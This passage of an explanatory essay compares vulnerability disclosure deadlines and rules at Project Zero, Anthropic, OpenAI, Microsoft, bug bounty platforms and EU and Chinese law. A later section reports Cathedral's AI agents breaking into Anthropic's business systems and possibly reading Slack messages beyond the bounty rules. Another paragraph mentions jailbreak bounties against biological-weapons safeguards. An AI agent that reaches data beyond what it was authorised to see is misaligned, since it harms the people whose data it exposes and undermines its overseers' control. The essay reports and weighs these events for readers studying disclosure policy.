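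Silvanovich also opposes varying the deadline by severity. A severe flaw does more harm when exploited, but attackers are no less likely to find a mild one. Vendors may reasonably tolerate minor flaws, such as a crash that nobody can exploit, but that doesn't make the flaws harder to find. Besides, the team reports only flaws it considers serious.

Severity is relevant to how long users should wait, because the harm from a delay depends on both the chance of an attack and the damage it would cause. But severity ratings are open to argument, and if a lower rating gave vendors more time, they would have a reason to argue for one. A deadline that ignores the rating removes that incentive, although it sometimes gives flaws of different severity the same amount of time.

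Before setting the timetable, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. Their main worry was that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still reorganising their work. They also warned that a very short deadline could push Project Zero's reports ahead of more dangerous ones from other finders, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the date might stop trying. This last objection follows from the incentive argument. In the invented example, the vendor hurries to avoid the £150,000 loss. If it will miss the date whatever it spends, it may as well save the £100,000. The team responded by lowering X in stages, which gives vendors over a year to prepare before it reaches 30 days.

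Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows some exceptions to its deadline. The team publishes after seven days if attackers are already using a flaw, and immediately if somebody else has made the details public. A vendor can also ask for earlier publication. Vendors aren't entitled to a delay, but the team may grant one when publication would probably cause very widespread harm that waiting would help to prevent.

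Project Zero has extended deadlines on five occasions in twelve years, covering ten of its 2,103 cases. The longest, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that affected a large share of the world's computers. Four were for flaws in Exynos modems, the chips that connect some phones to the mobile network, and lasted between 136 and 174 days. Another four were for flaws that attackers were already exploiting, where the normal limit was seven days and the team waited between 23 and 101. So the shortest deadline has been among the hardest to keep. Still, the team grants extensions in fewer than one case in 200, so most vendors can't plan on getting one. It also records each extension publicly, which lets other vendors see whether it is favouring anyone.

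### Anthropic's shorter and softer deadlines

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, uses its models to find flaws in other people's software. On 16 November 2026, three days after Project Zero's announcement, it shortened its own disclosure deadlines. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the company no longer believes the two assumptions behind its old 90-day deadline: that people would write fixes at human speed, and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw.

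For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if the severity is high or critical and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the other terms. A vendor that is making progress may get another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible seven more. If nobody replies within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator without pausing the original deadline. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before releasing full technical details.

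Anthropic's deadlines are stricter than Project Zero's, but it leaves itself far more room for judgement. It generally accepts the vendor's view of how severe a flaw is. It will agree a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. When it announced the new periods, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports had passed the existing 90-day limit without publication, and it gave those projects another 30 days. A vendor that knew this might reasonably doubt that the next deadline was final.

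There is a case for more leniency toward the volunteers who receive many of these reports and maintain much of the world's open-source software in their spare time. They have no sales to lose, so the threat of publication gives them less reason to hurry than it gives a company, and it doesn't give them more time to work on a fix. Anthropic offers a candidate patch where it can, and agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings. This may well speed up a volunteer's repair more than a deadline would.

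Anthropic's policy is also narrower than Project Zero's. It applies to open-source software, and to closed products only where Anthropic has obtained authorisation for the research. Project Zero reports flaws in commercial products without first getting permission. A finder that needs permission to examine a product may have to accept conditions in return, much as the hired tester did.

### The same flaw under each rule

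Suppose a finder reports a high-severity flaw on 15 January 2027 and the vendor releases a patch 47 days later, on 3 March. The table shows when details would become public under each rule, assuming that nobody is exploiting the flaw and no special exception applies.

| Rule | Date of publication | Days after the report | Compared with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90+30, Project Zero's old rule | 2 April | 77 | 30 days after |
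| Full 90 | 15 April | 90 | 43 days after |
| Full 60 | 16 March | 60 | 13 days after |
| Full 30 | 14 February | 30 | 17 days before |
| CERT/CC, 45 days | 1 March | 45 | 2 days before |
| Anthropic, 30 days | 14 February | 30 | 17 days before |
| Anthropic, with its 14-day extension | 28 February | 44 | 3 days before |

Project Zero would apply Full 90 to this flaw if the rule in force on the day of the report is the one that applies. The CERT/CC date holds only if CERT/CC keeps its present policy and does not negotiate another date with the vendor. 14 February 2027 is a Sunday followed by a US public holiday, so Google's 2015 weekend rule would have moved a 30-day deadline to the 16th.

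Full 90 keeps the details secret for 13 days longer than the rule it replaced. The two rules give the same date when the vendor takes exactly 60 days to patch. Under Full 90, publication comes later if the vendor is faster and sooner if it is slower. A vendor that patches on day 20 now gets 70 days of secrecy after the patch, which is hard to reconcile with Silvanovich's view that such secrecy is no longer useful. Project Zero accepted this anomaly to get a date that nobody has to calculate, and the anomaly will shrink as X falls.

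Under the 30-day rules, anyone can read about the flaw for 17 days before hospitals can install a patch. That gap assumes the repair takes 47 days whatever the deadline, as the table does, but deadlines are meant to shorten repairs. A 30-day limit would leave no gap if it made the vendor finish on day 29, but it would only add to the danger if the repair could not safely be done in less than 47 days.

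Anthropic would release some details on 14 February, or on 28 February with the extension, and would normally hold back the full technical account until 2 April, 30 days after the patch. It does not specify how much the first release would contain, and even a brief description of the login bypass might be enough for an attacker. If the vendor persuaded Anthropic that the flaw was only of medium severity, the deadline would move to 1 March, and the extension could move it to 15 March, after the patch. Project Zero's rule avoids such arguments over severity ratings.

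If attackers were already using the flaw, the normal date under both organisations' rules would be 22 January, and Anthropic could extend it to the 29th.

### What gives a finder the right to publish

A vendor never signs an agreement to meet a finder's deadline, so it owes the finder nothing if it misses the date. The finder usually doesn't need the vendor's permission to publish, because people may generally tell others what they have discovered unless a law forbids it or they have promised not to, as the hired tester has. In the United States, the First Amendment adds constitutional protection, and courts are especially wary of prior restraint, which is an order that forbids speech before it happens.

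Even an independent researcher may have agreed to more restrictions than they realise. The licence for a trial copy of the booking software, a website's terms of service or the rules of a bug bounty may restrict testing or publication. Whether a court would enforce the restriction depends on its wording and on the country. Computer misuse law mainly concerns how the finder got the information, so it can apply even if publishing the result is lawful.

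A vendor can also ask a court for an injunction. In August 2008 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned to speak at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, about weaknesses in the Boston subway's fare cards. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the subway, sued them and MIT. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the MBTA asked the court to stop the students from helping anyone get round the system's security or stating publicly that it had been compromised. It also wanted the students to give it enough information to reproduce and repair the flaws.

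On Saturday 9 August, the day before the talk, Judge Douglas Woodlock issued a temporary order barring the students from providing information or code that would help others attack the fare system. He considered that they were violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. According to SC Media's *Judge denies five month gag in transit hack case*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented the students, replied that the Act dealt with intrusions into computers. The students' side argued in the *Reply to Opposition to Motion for Reconsideration of Temporary Restraining Order* (2008) that the MBTA had not shown how the speech itself could be illegal.

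Ten days later a second judge, George O'Toole, let the order lapse and refused the MBTA's request to keep the students silent for five months. *Judge lifts gag order against those MIT students* (adamg, 2008) quotes the EFF as saying that the court thought the MBTA was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. By the time the order lapsed, the conference was over and the details were no longer secret. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2008), reported that the MBTA's own public court filings contained enough detail for a reader to repeat the attack.

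Commentators disagreed about what the students had won. Silverglate (2008), in *A legal setback for Charlie*, called it a victory for free speech. The journalist Dan Kennedy, whom adamg also quotes, thought it "not much of a victory for the First Amendment". Kennedy's caution seems right. According to the EFF, the judge relied on the likely meaning of a hacking statute, which is a narrower ground than a constitutional right to publish security flaws, and one federal trial judge's ruling does not bind others. The first order also shows that a vendor can stop publication at short notice, before any court has properly examined its claim.

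A finder who sets a deadline also risks being taken to court, because the vendor has 30 or 90 days' notice to seek an injunction. Google can afford to defend Project Zero against one, but a researcher working alone may not be able to, and might give way after a single letter from the vendor's lawyers. A vendor that expects this has less reason to take the researcher's deadline seriously.

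## The case for publishing only by agreement or through a public authority

A researcher who gives in to a vendor's lawyers publishes only when the vendor allows it, if at all. Supporters of publication by agreement want the researcher and vendor to agree on a date from the start, because the vendor knows how long a safe repair will take and the researcher knows how easy the flaw was to find. But the people at risk take no part in these talks, so some governments require vendors to involve a public authority.

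### Settling the date with the vendor

The international standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, assumes this kind of cooperation. It contains requirements and recommendations for vendors (ISO, 2018), and ISO confirmed in 2024 that it was still current. The table of contents from DIN, the German standards body, lists clauses on acknowledging reports, keeping exchanged information confidential, involving a coordinator and timing the public advisory. The standard does not set a deadline in days. Because it is addressed to vendors, a company can follow all of it even if the finder has not promised to wait.

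Microsoft has long argued for this approach. Its *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced the term "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible, with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Microsoft hoped the change would end a quarrel with supporters of full disclosure that was hindering cooperation.

The quarrel resumed in January 2015, when Project Zero's deadline for a flaw in a Microsoft product expired two days before Microsoft was due to fix it in its monthly patch release on 13 January. Microsoft asked Google to wait for the patch, but Google published anyway. Chris Betz, a senior director at Microsoft's security response centre, wrote in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'".

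Betz argued first that some flaws are harder to repair than others. A company can change its own online service more easily than a ten-year-old platform on which other firms have built tens of thousands of applications. Second, a warning without a patch helps few people, because most customers rely on the vendor's updates and take no other action. This answers Google's claim that users could protect themselves by switching a service off. A large hospital might close its booking page, but a small clinic may never read the advisory. Third, Betz reported that attackers exploited almost none of the privately reported flaws before a fix was available, but exploited flaws much more often when someone had published them before the fix. Betz gave no figures, though, and a vendor can count only the attacks that somebody detects.

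Two replies questioned Microsoft's motives. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) accused the company of forcing a self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier, when security firms depended on its business. OSVDB's *Microsoft's latest plea for CVD is as much propaganda as sincere* (2015), from the team behind a public vulnerability database, praised Microsoft's progress in handling reports but not its plea to other finders.

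According to a note at the end of Betz's article, Microsoft's policy allowed it to warn the public about an unpatched flaw in another company's product if the details were already public, if attackers were using the flaw, or if the vendor would not discuss it. So Microsoft did not think a vendor's consent was always necessary. It disagreed with Google mainly about vendors that reply and work on a patch but need more time. Google's 14-day grace period soon dealt with cases like the one in January, but Project Zero has now abolished it, so the same dispute could happen again.

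### OpenAI's open-ended timetable

OpenAI takes a position close to Microsoft's when its staff or AI systems find flaws in other people's software. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had left its timelines "open-ended by default" because it expected its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which could take longer to fix properly. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) still contains no deadline in the version dated 22 September 2025. OpenAI usually publishes only with the explicit consent of the vendor or the open-source maintainer.

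The exceptions are broad. OpenAI may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of attacks, if the vendor can't be reached, or if the vendor has not acted with "appropriate diligence". It may also publish if the law requires it, or if doing so is essential to protect people's safety or the public interest. It can instead take the finding to a national computer emergency team or to CISA. OpenAI decides when these conditions apply, and it reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether.

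OpenAI is therefore patient with vendors but doesn't let them veto publication. Because vendors have no deadline, the threat of publication gives them less reason to hurry.

OpenAI and Project Zero both expect AI to find many more flaws. OpenAI thinks maintainers will therefore need more time, while Project Zero thinks delay will be more dangerous for users because attackers have the same tools. Both could be right, in which case repairs would take longer than flaws can safely be kept secret. The backlog is already large. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight, though many of the projects may have received their reports only recently. Commercial vendors are busier too. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security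 company that normally discloses fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, disclosed 26 in a single day in May.

This backlog makes the case for agreement stronger than it was in 2015. A volunteer with forty reports can't fix every flaw by the same date, and publishing them all on that date would reveal the unfixed ones to attackers. If the finder and the volunteer talk, they can at least decide which flaws to fix first.

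### What bounty hunters agree to

OpenAI generally does not take part in bug bounties when it reports flaws to others, so it avoids their conditions. Most independent researchers who want to be paid have to accept those conditions. They may then have to keep the flaw as confidential as a hired tester would, even if they earn nothing because somebody else reported it first.

Anthropic runs a bounty programme for flaws in its own systems through HackerOne, which manages such programmes for companies. Under the rules dated 7 May 2026, finders give Anthropic full rights to use the data in their reports to address the flaws, including by sharing it with others. They must not exploit a flaw further than necessary to prove it exists. The company promises not to take legal action against finders who follow the rules in good faith, but it alone decides who has done so. It also promises to acknowledge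 reports within three business days.

Anthropic supports "researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover" and says its request concerns only timing. But it asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists, to the public or to any third party, "until you have received written confirmation from us", and it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. Anthropic promises never to restrict finders from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Many hired testers don't have this freedom, which matters when several companies have made the same mistake.

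OpenAI began with similar terms. Its bug bounty, opened in April 2023, required finders to keep quiet until the company authorised publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days of a report (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Culafi, a journalist at TechTarget, that this was "shortsighted". She said that the best researchers won't sign non-disclosure agreements without guaranteed pay, and that the public should hear about flaws a company chooses not to fix. In its current reporting guidance, OpenAI offers to work out a publication date with the finder once it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, which leaves open what happens if it never has either.

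Google has traditionally asked finders to give it reasonable notice before publishing, but not to get its permission. A finder who publishes too soon usually forfeits the reward, though Google considers such cases individually. The finder still makes the final decision, and publishing early does not break a promise to stay silent.

AI companies treat safeguard bypasses, commonly called jailbreaks, separately. Anthropic excludes them from its HackerOne bounty and asks researchers to email them to a different address. OpenAI's bounty for safety problems, such as harmful actions by its AI agents, also excludes jailbreaks. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, the company runs periodic private bounties for them. One in 2025 offered $25,000 for a single method that would defeat the biological-weapons safeguards of its ChatGPT agent. Participants had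 to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings.

OpenAI had an obvious reason for this secrecy, since anyone can copy a working prompt. But a ban on disclosing findings also stops participants from telling the public that the safeguards failed, even without revealing the method. A narrower agreement could keep only the prompts and answers secret and let participants report whether their attempts succeeded.

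### If the company never confirms

A finder who hears nothing more from a company on HackerOne can formally ask to make the report public. Under the platform's default setting, HackerOne publishes the report within 30 days if the company has marked the flaw as resolved and neither approves nor refuses the request. The company can therefore prevent publication by refusing or by leaving the report unresolved.

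HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* give finders a last resort when a company doesn't answer. The finder must follow up at least once every 30 days and may publish if the company hasn't responded to the formal request after 180 days, unless the company's own policy forbids it. An earlier version from July 2019, quoted in binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), also covered companies unwilling to give a timetable. The newer wording appears to let a company keep a finder quiet indefinitely by answering each request with a refusal. On a personal blog, binreaper argues that such terms let vendors suppress findings permanently, but considers HackerOne the best for researchers among the four platforms compared.

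The last resort may not be available to someone who reports a flaw to Anthropic. The company tells finders to follow HackerOne's guidelines, but its request that they stay silent until they receive written confirmation could count as a policy that forbids publication. The request also covers disclosure to third parties, so asking CERT/CC for help would go against it too.

The finder could publish anyway. Anthropic might then refuse the reward and decide that its promise not to sue no longer applies. It might not win a lawsuit, because a court could read a sentence beginning with "please" as a request rather than a contractual duty. But a researcher working alone has little reason to test this in court over a reward of a few thousand dollars. Anthropic could remove most of this uncertainty by adding a date after which silence counts as confirmation.

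### Project Glasswing's confidentiality terms

Large companies sometimes accept secrecy too, in exchange for a tool they can't get elsewhere. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that is exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities. The organisations included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, the original terms kept the findings inside the programme.

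On 18 May the US congressman Josh Gottheimer released a letter asking Anthropic to cancel this restriction. In the letter, which his office reproduced in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), he argued that a large hospital with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that rely on similar software. He wanted participants to share findings with trusted organisations after some vetting, and urged OpenAI to allow the same in its own programme for security researchers.

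Anthropic disputed part of this account. A spokesperson told Reuters that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA". Participants had asked for confidentiality, and Anthropic had written it into their agreements. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that participants wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. Anthropic had already begun telling participants the week before that they could share findings more widely, so it is doubtful that the letter alone caused the change, although Quartz (2026) reports that others had also been pressing for it.

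Anthropic and Gottheimer may both have been right about the old terms. Secrecy made sense for flaws in a participant's own installation, but the terms also covered flaws in software that many other organisations use. The agreement kept participants from warning those organisations, whether or not anyone called it an NDA.

Participants may now share findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. They must still follow the usual norms of responsible disclosure, which The Next Web takes to include allowing time for patching and limiting details that would help attackers. According to American Banker, JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, can now warn small regional banks. But sharing is at each participant's discretion, so a small bank outside the programme still depends on a larger competitor's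 willingness to warn it, and will usually learn of a flaw later.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

Five months later, the flaws were in Anthropic's own systems. Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, ran AI agents against those systems under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. On 26 October 2026 the Washington Post reported on a draft of Cathedral's findings. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarises the startup's account that the agents got in through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software and reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

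Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of business systems, but said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). In a statement quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day.

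Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how Cathedral behaved and how much its findings matter. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's reporting, says Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules, not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice in security research and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. It called the findings a wake-up call for American companies. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

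Each company had a commercial interest in its own version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government and business, so a break-in at a famous AI company is good advertising. Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data.

Anthropic's rules from May forbid finders to read communications stored on its systems, unless they come across them by accident, and require them to report any data they reach inadvertently. If Cathedral's agents opened even a few Slack messages on purpose, that would be hard to reconcile with the rules. Cathedral has a better defence if the agents came across the messages while proving that the route worked. Logs of the agents' actions could probably settle this. Under the bounty terms, however, Anthropic decides whether the finder acted in good faith, even though the findings embarrass it. A coordinator or other neutral third party would be a more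 credible judge.

The people who could have used the technical details got few of them. Chowdhary notes that nobody had named the suppliers or the vulnerabilities. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic had switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had repaired it. Secrecy was sensible until then, but other customers of those suppliers might now want to check whether anyone had used the same route against them, and the product's name would help them more than the name of the startup's most famous target.

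### When the law sends the finding to a public authority

In these disputes, a finder and a company argued over information that other people needed. A public authority could act for those people. It might know which hospitals run the faulty booking software and warn them privately before attackers hear of the flaw. It could also bring together vendors whose products share a component, and extend the deadline when early publication would endanger something like a power grid.

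The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, gives authorities part of this role. The Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, and its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. They apply when a manufacturer, which includes a software vendor, learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. The vendor then has to report three times:

- Within 24 hours it sends an early warning.
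- Within 72 hours of learning of the attacks it sends a fuller notification, with general information about the product, the flaw and the exploit, and any measures that it has taken or that users can take.
- Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available it sends a final report.

The same 24-hour and 72-hour limits apply to severe security incidents that affect a product, but the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

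The vendor reports through a single online platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a designated national response team, normally in the country where the vendor has its main base. The team shares the report with its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, but may delay this for as long as security strictly requires. The vendor must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. If the vendor doesn't do so in time, the national team may. From 11 December 2027, vendors must also have a policy on coordinated disclosure and publish information about flaws once they have released a fix.

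China gives the state a larger role. Its Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since 1 September 2021, give a vendor two days to report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The ministry shares the reports with the national computer emergency team and with a centre under the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

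The regulations only encourage independent finders to report flaws, but they restrict what finders may publish. Finders may not publish a flaw before the vendor has provided a remedy. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must discuss it with the vendor and report to the two ministries, which assess the case before publication. Finders also may not release tools made to exploit a flaw, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the vendor.

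| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The vendor | The vendor |
| Which flaws | Those that attackers are exploiting | Any vulnerability in the vendor's product |
| To whom | A national response team and ENISA | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| First time limit | 24 hours | Two days |
| Publication by an independent finder before a fix | The Act does not forbid it | Only after the two ministries have assessed the case |

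A duty to report a flaw is different from a right to publish it. If the researcher tells the vendor about the login bypass before anyone has attacked it, the vendor doesn't yet have to tell the authorities in the EU, and the researcher may publish, subject to the ordinary law and any promises they have made. If the vendor later learns that attackers are using the flaw, it must tell the authorities within a day, but the researcher's freedom to publish stays the same. In China the vendor would have to tell the ministry within two days of learning of the flaw, and the researcher would have to stay silent until the vendor had a remedy or the ministries had assessed the case. Neither law gives the hospital's patients a right to see the report.

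In December 2021 the Chinese ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool that much of the world's server software uses. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had found the flaw and, as coordinated disclosure recommends, reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the tool.

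### Delay, leaks and government use of flaws

The oldest objection to publication by agreement is that a vendor can delay publication by continuing to talk. Microsoft and OpenAI answer this with exceptions for vendors that don't respond, and OpenAI also makes one for vendors that don't try hard enough. These exceptions work for unresponsive vendors, but less well for a vendor that sends a progress report every month, because the finder has to decide when slow work has become bad faith, and the vendor will dispute that decision.

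The parties could agree on a default date at the start and let a coordinator rule on extensions. This would keep some pressure on the vendor while allowing for difficult repairs, much as CERT/CC's 45-day period does. But the coordinator has to be willing to refuse extensions, and even finders with a published deadline can hesitate to publish. In June 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication, with another 168 due to reach it within a month.

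Bringing in an authority adds a risk of leaks. Every official who reads a report could lose it or sell it, and a central database of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for attackers. In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act, more than fifty security specialists warned of this in an open letter to EU lawmakers. They also feared that governments would use the reports for spying, and that researchers would become less willing to tell vendors what they had found.

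The Act partly addresses the worry about leaks. It requires reports only on flaws that at least one attacker already knows, calls for general information instead of a working exploit, and lets the national team withhold information that would be dangerous to share. A leak could still expose a flaw to many more attackers, but it would reveal less than a leak from a database of every flaw that vendors know about. The Chinese rule is harder to defend on this ground because it also covers flaws that attackers may not have found.

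Governments may also want to exploit the flaws themselves. In its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft judged that China's reporting rule had probably contributed to the growing use of previously unknown flaws by attackers based in China. Microsoft inferred this from timing and did not show that any particular report had reached an attacker. In the United States, the National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows secret for years and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. Somebody stole the exploit and published it in April 2017, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world, disrupting hospitals across England.

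Defenders of reporting to an authority can reply that the NSA didn't need a reporting law to get EternalBlue, and that intelligence agencies will find or buy flaws whatever vendors have to report. Microsoft had also released a patch in March 2017, and many of the victims were organisations that had not installed it. Both points are fair, but a reporting law can still give an agency flaws it would otherwise have had to look for. The finder's right to publish makes those flaws less useful. In the EU, a government that wanted to exploit a reported flaw could not count on it staying secret, because an independent researcher might publish it at any time. The Chinese rules remove much of that uncertainty until the vendor has a remedy.

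## Whether deadlines speed up fixes, and what they cost users

Google and Microsoft have argued about deadlines mainly from their own experience. Economists have studied their effects using patch dates from the early 2000s and a model of how vendors behave. Project Zero and Anthropic now keep public records of what happens to the flaws they report, so outsiders can check some of the claims.

### Why a vendor left alone patches late

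Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled two decisions. A vendor decides when to release a patch, and a public body such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep the flaw secret. A patch costs more to produce in a hurry, but users suffer more attacks the longer they wait for it. In simplified form, the vendor chooses the day t that makes this sum as small as possible:

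V = C(t) + λL(t, T)

C(t) is the cost of finishing the patch by day t. L(t, T) is users' expected loss if the patch arrives on day t and the flaw becomes public on day T. λ (lambda) is the share of that loss that the vendor bears, for instance through lost sales. Someone who weighed everyone's costs equally would set λ at 1. A vendor's λ is usually lower, so the vendor takes longer to release a patch than is best for everyone together.

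Suppose, using invented figures, that a patch for the booking software costs £300,000 to finish in 30 days and £150,000 in 60, with the cost halving each time the schedule doubles. Hospitals and patients lose £10,000 a day until the patch arrives, and the vendor bears a quarter of that loss. The total cost is £600,000 if the patch arrives on day 30 and £750,000 if it arrives on day 60. But the vendor pays £375,000 for day 30 and only £300,000 for day 60, so the vendor takes 60 days.

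Now CERT/CC announces that it will publish on day 30, and publication would raise users' losses to £50,000 a day. Each day past the deadline would cost the vendor £12,500 and save it less than £10,000 in engineering, so the vendor finishes the fix on day 30.

If CERT/CC chose day 20 instead, meeting the date would cost the vendor £450,000, so it would do better to miss it and patch around day 27. Users would then be exposed for a week to everyone who had read the advisory, and the total cost would be nearly £880,000, more than if there were no deadline.

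In the full model, Arora and colleagues found that the vendor typically patches later than is best for society, and that the public body should shorten the secrecy period to speed it up. Sometimes the patch then arrives on the day of disclosure. They also found that a longer period does not always produce a better patch, which weakens vendors' usual argument for more time. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, the public body can justify publishing sooner, but this may leave other users worse off. For example, a large hospital might close its booking page while a small clinic leaves its own open to attack.

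How strongly the threat of disclosure motivates a developer depends on λ, the share of users' losses that the developer bears. A volunteer who maintains free software bears almost none of those losses, except through pride or conscience, so the model gives little reason to expect a deadline to speed up the volunteer's work.

### What publication did to patch times

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied patch dates using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran the Bugtraq mailing list. They estimated that publishing a flaw raised a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment to nearly two and a half times its earlier level. For example, if a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any day while the flaw was secret, publication would raise that to nearly 5%, and the average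 wait would fall from 50 days to a little over 20.

In the study's data, vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source vendors. Vendors responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC disclosed the flaw.

The result depends on statistical adjustment. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, replotted the figures, which cover 2001 to 2003, and the raw curves did not support the popular belief that publicity makes vendors fix flaws faster. But raw curves can mislead. If finders report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first, privately reported flaws will be fixed sooner even if secrecy itself has no effect. The 2010 study adjusted for severity, which corrects this problem to the extent that severity ratings are accurate.

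The study is still the best evidence that vendors respond to publicity, but it measured what happened after publication. A deadline is meant to get a flaw fixed before then, through the threat of publication. If a vendor hurries only once attackers can read about the flaw, the fix may come too late. The data also come from a time when users often installed patches by hand.

### Project Zero's record

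Project Zero has applied a deadline for longer and more consistently than most finders. It introduced its 14-day grace period on 13 February 2015. Between then and 29 July 2025, it reported 1,927 flaws that vendors either fixed or left open. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) within the grace period. The remaining 60 (3%) became public without a patch.

The two-week grace period accounts for most of the improvement in on-time fixes, since the share fixed within 90 days hardly changed. Subtracting these figures from the team's lifetime totals leaves 204 flaws from before February 2015, of which vendors fixed 169, or 83%, in time. Under the rule that Project Zero adopted in November 2026, which has no grace period, all 298 flaws that were fixed late or not at all would have become public before a fix. Some vendors would presumably have finished sooner if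 they had known they would not get the extra two weeks.

These figures have no control group, so nobody knows how quickly the same vendors would have fixed the same flaws without a deadline. Project Zero reports that one vendor's response to flaws in the same product became 40% faster over seven years, and that another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates. Both changes are consistent with the theory that deadlines speed up fixes, but many vendors were also hiring security staff and automating their updates during those years.

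A second problem is that deadlines may delay other fixes. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline. If engineers only move a flaw to the front of the queue, the users it affects get a fix sooner, but those affected by the flaws behind it wait longer. Google's numbers would look just as good in that case. The team wants more finders to set deadlines, so that vendors have to hire enough people to deal with every report and rank them all by impact. That may happen at a large company, but deadlines won't give a project with two volunteers any more staff.

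The team's weekly list of reports has more recent data. The table below counts the 46 flaws the team reported between January and early August 2026, all of which had reached their 90-day deadline by Project Zero's update of 3 November. "Resolved" includes any reports the vendor closed without a fix.

| Days after the report | Resolved by then | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 31 |
| 60 | 21 | 25 |
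| 90 | 37 | 9 |

Vendors resolved fifteen of the 46 between day 70 and day 90, after a long stretch in which they closed very few, as one would expect if they time their fixes to the deadline. The deadline may have hurried them or allowed them to take their time, and in either case a shorter one might bring some of those patches forward. But many of the fixes came in batches from a few companies, such as Samsung, Adobe and the chip designer Imagination, so a handful of release schedules may explain most of the pattern.

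Vendors fixed three of the nine late flaws within 101 days and had not fixed the other six by 3 November. Five of those six were in Google's Android or Pixel products, and the oldest had been open for 231 days. Google's own product teams evidently don't always respond to the threat of disclosure either.

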